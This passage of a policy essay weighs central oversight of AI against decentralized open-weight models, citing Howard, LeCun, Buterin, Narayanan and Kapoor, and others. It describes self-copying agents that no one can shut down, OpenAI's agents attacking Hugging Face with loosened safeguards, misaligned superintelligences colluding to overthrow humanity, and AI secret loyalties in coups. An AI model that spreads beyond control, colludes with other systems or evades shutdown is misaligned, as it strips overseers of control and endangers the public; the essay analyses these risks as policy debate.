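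The gap in computing power supports this view. A leading laboratory has many thousands of data-centre GPUs, far more capacity than a loose agent could get from even a huge botnet of television boxes. A stronger model can also help defenders. Mythos reportedly found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave the model's first users a head start in repairing their systems.

Critics replied in 2025 that closed models' lead over open ones is too short. Open models were less than a year behind, and DeepSeek's R1 had just come close to the best closed models with little warning. Nolan reports that Bengio estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, and that he thinks this gap does little to reduce the danger.

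Six months gives owners little time to repair vulnerable machines. Suppose a closed model finds a weakness, and owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines each year. When an equally capable open model arrives six months later, 71 per cent of the machines will still be vulnerable. Even if owners repaired half every two months, an eighth would still be vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that software in critical infrastructure can go without repairs for years or even decades, because operators can't interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business.

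The defenders also need access to the stronger model. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos were all American technology companies, and the Bank of England had to press for British banks to get access. In biology, even access to a stronger model might not be enough. Amodei worries that AI could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years at best.

Critics also argued that laboratories are secretive. In early 2025, Anthropic had perhaps the strongest disclosure policy of any laboratory, but it promised to publish safety results only for models it had deployed. A warning sign in an unreleased model could therefore have stayed private. Researchers disagreed about what would count as serious evidence of a loss of control, and a warning from one laboratory would not oblige another to withhold its weights.

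The record since then is mixed. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but only after Hugging Face had reported it. A company would face less pressure to disclose an attack if the victim stayed silent or didn't know it had been attacked.

The view is probably right that the most powerful uncontrolled system would first appear in a laboratory. Governments still cannot ignore open models, because the laboratories' advantage lasts only months and helps only those they choose to protect. The view is also a poor argument against oversight itself. If the worst dangers start in a handful of laboratories, inspectors know where to look, and the models there can still be shut down.

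## How do proponents of decentralization answer?

Inspectors who can shut down the most powerful models also gain power over everyone who relies on them. Proponents of decentralization want to spread capable AI among many independent holders so that none can dominate, and they consider the inspectors' power the greater danger. They have five main answers to the case for oversight. Most proponents were thinking of people who misuse AI rather than agents that nobody controls, so not every answer applies to such agents. Those about strengthening society's defences apply best, because fixing a server's security flaws keeps an agent out whether or not anyone controls the agent.

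### The switch as a source of power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, criticises a proposal to license the most advanced models. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. The only way to prevent misuse, he says, is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But the people who run the service still have the full model, and everyone else who wants power will try to join them, pay to train a rival or steal the weights. In his view, a licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology on the planet, and might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

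Howard thinks licensing would be a mistake in both of the futures he considers. If AI stops well short of superintelligence, licensing is an unnecessary burden, though one society can live with. If AI becomes the most powerful force in history, licensing leaves control of it to a few companies and officials.

An important case falls in between, an agent that is nowhere near superintelligent but could still cripple a hospital's computers. Howard would deal with ordinary misuse through liability, which may make owners more careful but doesn't stop an agent that is already loose. And if AI becomes as powerful as it is in his second future, a copy that nobody controls might be as dangerous as one that a tyrant controls.

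He also writes that models "don't do anything themselves" and are harmless until someone connects them to a system that can act. This is true of a file of weights, but once someone connects the model to a harness, the agent can keep acting without further human decisions. A rule about how people use models therefore covers the launch, but there may be nobody to apply it to afterwards.

In June 2026 an export-control letter from the US government led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for everyone in an evening, which gave Howard's side a concrete example. Carlos Granier, a technology founder, argues in *The Kill Switch Was the Preview* that this was possible only because people used Fable 5 over a network, and that a model distributed as a file has no such switch. He accepts that advanced models are dangerous, but asks what would prevent whoever controls the switch from using it for other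 purposes. Open weights give people an "exit", a model that nobody can take away from them, and he thinks the possibility of exit restrains those in power.

Others reacted similarly. Granier mentions advice to keep model files on one's own disk as insurance. He also cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who argued the same week that society would not tolerate a world in which a few models captured all the value. Granier notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest backer, so Nadella had a commercial interest in saying this.

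The June episode is evidence of a much narrower power than the one Howard fears. The government could withdraw Fable 5 but couldn't make the model work for it, though a government could still use the threat of a shutdown to extract favours. The controls also met resistance in court and in Congress, and they lasted less than three weeks.

Granier would put legal duties on whoever deploys a model, such as a hospital or a lender, and none on the person who publishes the weights. That makes sense for misuse, but an agent whose owner has died has no deployer left to regulate. The nearest substitute is the company that rents out the server the agent runs on, so the rule would have to cover hosting companies as well.

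Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, give the most detailed account of how a few people could abuse control of AI. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, lists three risk factors:

- Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- An AI system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that helps them seize power, for example by developing weapons or planning strategy.

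Replacing soldiers and officials with an AI workforce might remove an obstacle to coups, because people who plan a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

A coup of this kind is almost the opposite of loss of control, since the AI does exactly what its masters want. Training a model to obey one person without question might make it easier to shut down, but would also make it ideal for a plotter. An off switch that several independent bodies can use, however, could stop both a plotter's AI workforce and an agent that is out of control.

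Davidson and colleagues support oversight despite the danger of coups. They want governments to supervise leading AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also want projects to audit their models for secret loyalties and share access with multiple stakeholders. Projects could share this access over a network without publishing their weights.

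A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a cynical leader might use such supervision to install allies in AI companies. But wide distribution could also help coup plotters. The essay *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once open models have abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos, a smaller group could disrupt important digital infrastructure at an opportune moment.

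The argument about power is a good reason to divide control of any off switch among several bodies, but it doesn't provide a way to stop an agent that has no off switch. Granier accepts that open weights don't make the danger disappear.

### Rival systems that check one another

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that problem in a 2024 interview with Time magazine. He argued that if an AI system behaves badly, whether through poor design or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved systems will take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, so he doesn't expect most systems to need taking down.

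Mark Zuckerberg makes a broader version of the argument in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair software. Defenders would also have more computing power than criminals, so they could get more out of the same model.

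A large company could rent more computing power in minutes than a loose agent could get from a huge botnet of television boxes. If the outcome depended only on computing power, the defenders would usually win.

However, a defender has to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has 500 machines, and its AI has a 99 per cent chance of making each one safe. The chance that at least one machine remains open is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. An equally good AI therefore doesn't make the company safe from an agent that can try every machine. The comparison with lawyers fails because a court hears both sides before anything happens, whereas a company may learn of an intruder only after the damage.

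Defenders have a big advantage because they can share repairs. When somebody finds a flaw in a common program, one correction protects everyone who installs it. This favours defenders wherever software updates itself, but not on cheap household devices that may never get an update. Attackers can also use published corrections to learn what to look for, as the Toronto worm showed.

The systems that are supposed to check one another may also fail together. Suppose a company runs three AI monitors, and each misses 20 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks exploit a flaw that all three share, and that the other misses are still independent. Each monitor still misses 20 per cent overall, but about 5.4 per cent of attacks get past all three. Adding more monitors with the same flaw would not bring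 that below 5 per cent.

Howard makes a related argument against licensing, citing a warning by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a market with only a handful of developers would be a "monoculture" with worse security. They are right, but publishing weights doesn't solve the problem, because a million people who download the same Qwen model all have the same design. How well rival systems can check one another depends more on the number of different designs than on the number of owners.

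Even models from different companies may be too similar. Daniel Kokotajlo and others raised this problem in an online debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, in which a misaligned superintelligence kills most of humanity. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the commenter abramdemski argued that even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would train their models with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, added that several misaligned superintelligences might work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter answered that one of them might side with humans in return for a larger share. That seems a weak safeguard, since humans could not enforce the bargain.

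Nobody has evidence about rival superintelligences. The agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face came from one company, so their attack is a warning about related models rather than competing ones.

Decentralization also depends on rivals staying roughly equal in capability. The 80,000 Hours interview with Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin describes a worst case in which progress comes in sudden jumps. Whoever made the first jump could make all the later ones before anyone else and then take over.

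LeCun's answer works better against today's loose agents, which are far weaker than the best models. But a well-behaved AI that finds a loose agent on somebody's server has no right to delete it. It can block the agent's traffic or alert the host, but it can act as the police only if a state gives it legal authority. LeCun's answer therefore brings back some of the central power that decentralization is meant to avoid.

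Zuckerberg wants to offer personal agents to billions of people, including free versions, and to sell extra computing power by auction. If those agents ran on Meta's servers, Meta could shut them off. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argues that a personal agent from one of the world's largest platforms doesn't give its user personal control over AI. Meta's downloadable models do give users that control, but Meta can't shut them off.

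### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin offers a more careful version of decentralization. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* objects both to speeding up all technology and to putting dangerous technology under one authority. It proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defence more than attack and holding back some others. The "d" also stands for "decentralized", among other things, and Buterin favours defences that people can use without trusting a central authority.

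In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Wiblin and Harris (2024) discuss four kinds of defence with Buterin. The last column of the table applies each to an uncontrolled agent.

| Kind of defence | Example | Effect on an uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Fortifications, satellite internet | Helps people recover from an attack, but doesn't stop the agent |
| Biological | New vaccines, cleaner indoor air | Limits the harm if an agent spreads a disease |
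| Cyber | Software with fewer exploitable errors | Leaves the agent fewer machines to break into |
| Information | Tools that help people recognise false claims | Makes it harder for the agent to deceive people for money or access |

Cyber defence has the most direct effect. Suppose an agent's copies would double every two days if none were removed, and internet providers remove them as fast as they removed Mirai under quarantine, which would halve their number every 3.8 days if copying stopped. The number of copies would still grow. Now suppose better software made vulnerable machines twice as hard to find. If finding them was what limited the agent's speed, the copies would take four days to double without removals, and the same rate of removal would slowly eliminate them.

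Buterin applied the idea to superintelligence in his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*. He accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument, but doubted that the AI would win so easily at the end. The scenario assumes extremely advanced technology, and he thinks people would then have much better defences too. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He also wants people to have AI that runs on their own machines and is "explicitly loyal to them".

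His main argument against central oversight in that essay is that a powerful AI could take over a top-down defence system and use it to attack. He therefore wants society to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. An authority with access to every computer would indeed be an attractive target for an agent that nobody controls.

Kokotajlo replies that societies sometimes have to go after a threat instead of only defending against it. Police pursue murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case. He also points out that nobody in the scenario ever learns how to make an AI loyal, so having one on your own laptop might not protect you. By the time people need advanced defences, he adds, the only systems able to design them may be misaligned, and those systems could fund many impressive projects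 while neglecting the few that matter.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on coups, was more optimistic. He thinks well-behaved AI could be six months behind and still be useful, because an AI takeover that depends on building factories and robots would take years. He sees this as a reason not to merge all the leading AI projects into one. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that people would build defences in time. He observed that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared, and that Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences. His objection also applies to threats less capable than superintelligence. For example, quarantine worked against the Mirai botnet, but internet providers have little reason to pay for it.

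The disagreement matters less for a loose agent built on today's open models, because defenders have better and more obedient models. In that case d/acc is one of the most useful answers to loss of control. It makes the agent's work harder even if nobody knows who launched it or where it is running. But it doesn't remove the agent from machines it already controls, and it works only after somebody has paid for the defences.

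In 2024 Buterin rejected slowing or pausing AI, according to Wiblin and Harris. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Buterin Sounds Alarm* reports that by January 2025 he wanted the world to have a "soft pause" available, in addition to the defences he favours. His shared hardware switch is meant to provide that pause. One of the best-known advocates of decentralization therefore accepts a global off switch for industrial AI hardware, as long as no single country or company can use it against an opponent.

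His earlier essay also suggests a way to prevent some accidents. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* reports that he prefers AI that works with people to AI that acts autonomously. If people mostly built AI that way, there would be fewer autonomous agents to lose control of, but anyone with open weights could still build them.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

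Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton University, think governments should prepare for dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and adjust to them.

Proponents of decentralization call the policy they reject nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons. They argue that it would need increasingly strict controls as AI gets cheaper, and that it would leave society dependent on a few companies. If a dangerous model leaked anyway, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would be unprepared. They favor resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which comes mostly from measures outside the model, such as email filters against fraud and better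 security for power grids.

Narayanan and Kapoor address loss of control more directly than Howard does. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, but say defences against misuse would also help against a misaligned system. That is largely right, because a power company that can restore service after an attack by a criminal can probably also restore it after an attack by an AI agent.

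Their expectation of slow change is less reassuring. A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool, but an agent that copies itself can spread without anyone adopting it, as long as it has suitable machines to run on. Resilience also works better when incidents are small and frequent, so that people can learn what to repair, than when the first incident is one they can't recover from.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that once a leading model has a dangerous ability, it becomes steadily cheaper to build another model with the same ability. There is usually some time before almost anyone has access to the ability. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences.

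For uncontrolled agents, this could mean that hosting companies start checking customers more carefully as soon as a closed model passes a realistic replication test. It would also mean repairing software quickly, since a six-month buffer leaves owners little time.

The buffer exists only if the first model with the ability is closed, or too expensive for most people to run. Decentralists who rely on it therefore need closed developers to stay ahead. If a company published the weights of the world's most capable model, defenders would have no buffer. Meta moved somewhat in that direction in August 2026, when it said it would soon release a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model.

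Decentralists also have a test for individual releases, called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask how much an open model adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine or a closed model. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
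3. Consider the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the extra risk that open models bring.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against that extra risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They concluded that research at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

Someone who wanted to launch an uncontrolled agent would probably have gained little from Muse Glimmer, for example, which Meta released on 10 August 2026. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* describes it as a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta designed it for agents, so it can plan a task, use tools and recover when a step fails, which a self-copying agent also needs to do. But Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's chain of copies, was already public and is about the same size.

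Comparing each model only with the models already available lets small increases in risk accumulate. If each release raised the risk by 5 per cent over the last one, 20 releases would make it about 2.7 times as high, although each might look acceptable when it came out. A government could avoid this by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2025.

The test also needs a suitable comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues designed it for misuse, which it compares with what a criminal could have done otherwise. For an uncontrolled agent, the obvious comparison is an ordinary botnet such as Kimwolf, which needed no language model for its attacks. But police can arrest a botnet's operator, so an uncontrolled agent may go on for longer. It therefore has some marginal risk even if it does no more damage per day than a botnet.

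### Rules that bind only the law-abiding

The last of the five answers is that oversight would restrict honest people but not the dangerous copies. Howard argued in 2023 that companies, governments and organised criminals would all get powerful models whatever the rules were, while the public would have only narrow services. He also thought limits on training would fail, because people could pool their gaming computers to train a model. No leading model is publicly known to have been trained this way.

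The July attack on Hugging Face strengthened the argument. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards blocked them. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its attacking agents for the test, so in this case the restrictions hampered only the defender.

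This is probably the best real example in favour of open models, and it involves a kind of loss of control, since OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. But it shows that defenders need a capable model without safeguards that block their work, and open weights are only one way to provide that. A closed developer could approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model, though Hugging Face would then have depended on a company's permission.

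GLM-5.2 also directed the spreading agent in Anthropic's October experiment. Publishing such a model helps both defenders and attackers, and we can't tell from one successful defence which side gains more.

The answer is strongest against rules for copies that are already public. A ban on possessing Qwen3.6-27B would not stop a person who ignores it, or an agent whose owner is dead. The answer is much weaker against checks before release, because those apply to developers, who are few, easy to find and mostly law-abiding. Hardly anyone who wants to launch an uncontrolled agent could train a leading model, so nearly all of them depend on one of those developers, at home or abroad, to publish one.

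### What open-model developers said in 2026

The clearest response from an open-model developer is Zuckerberg's essay, published the same day as Muse Glimmer. He cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of companies using open models to patch vulnerabilities, although Fortune says Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack and understand its extent. He lists humanity's control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta takes seriously, but his general remedy is the balance of power, which doesn't explain how a hosting company would find a stray agent. He also said that restricting foreign open models would not be an effective solution, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

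The Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg lays out Meta's new vision for AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, like Meta, have backed open models, arguing that wide availability is the best defence against threats including uncontrolled AI. This comes close to addressing agents that no authority can shut down, but it is still LeCun's argument about rivals and depends on the same assumptions.

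Hugging Face had more direct experience. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion from beginning to end, and that the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, then asked OpenAI to publish records of the agents' actions so that all researchers could study them. The Indian Express' *'Unprecedented event': Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI* reports that he also wanted $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences with open and closed models. Granting either request would help defenders against agents of any kind.

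On 4 November, Delangue said the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero" and presented open models as part of the answer to AI's risks. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) rightly treats this estimate as a personal judgement rather than a measurement. Even if he is right, an agent that no authority can shut down could do serious harm without threatening humanity's survival.

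He has also argued that companies can use safety as a cover for business interests, as Turing Post reported in May in *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue*. That may be true of some closed developers. But Hugging Face's own business depends on people sharing models, and Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the company, sells the chips that run them. Both sides' commercial interests are a reason to examine their claims carefully.

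None of these statements addresses the replication studies by Palisade and the Toronto group. The most direct statement about loss of control from an open-model developer is probably the risk framework that Z.AI helped write, but it doesn't cover replication. Developers of open models have said a lot about misuse and the concentration of power, but very little about who would stop an agent running on their models if its owner couldn't.

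### Where the two camps agree

Hardly anyone in either camp wants to search home computers for stray agents. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who has proposed building checks on training into AI chips, as saying that policing personal computers would be highly unacceptable. MIRI's researchers agree, although they want some of the strictest controls on training.

Both camps also fear concentrated power. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, agreed with Buterin that an "open source bad" mentality carries risks and that one country or company shouldn't try to dominate AI. He wants governments to coordinate internationally, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council.

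Supporters and opponents of open models also agree on much of the practical work. Zuckerberg proposes that leading AI companies help the government secure critical infrastructure and give it unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can start repairing weaknesses early. Anthropic gave its first Mythos users a similar head start. People can support faster repairs and better incident reporting whether or not they think open models should be legal.

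Some people on both sides also support safety checks before a release, at least in principle. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether its releases meet them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who says he has never advocated a ban on open models, wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, take a middle position and call for stronger safeguards, a more resilient society and common standards for open releases. They note that OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, but that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

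The camps still disagree about who should run the tests and whether a failure should block a release. Meta would leave that decision to its own directors, while Bengio wants a public regulator to make it. Business Standard reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration told developers it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests.
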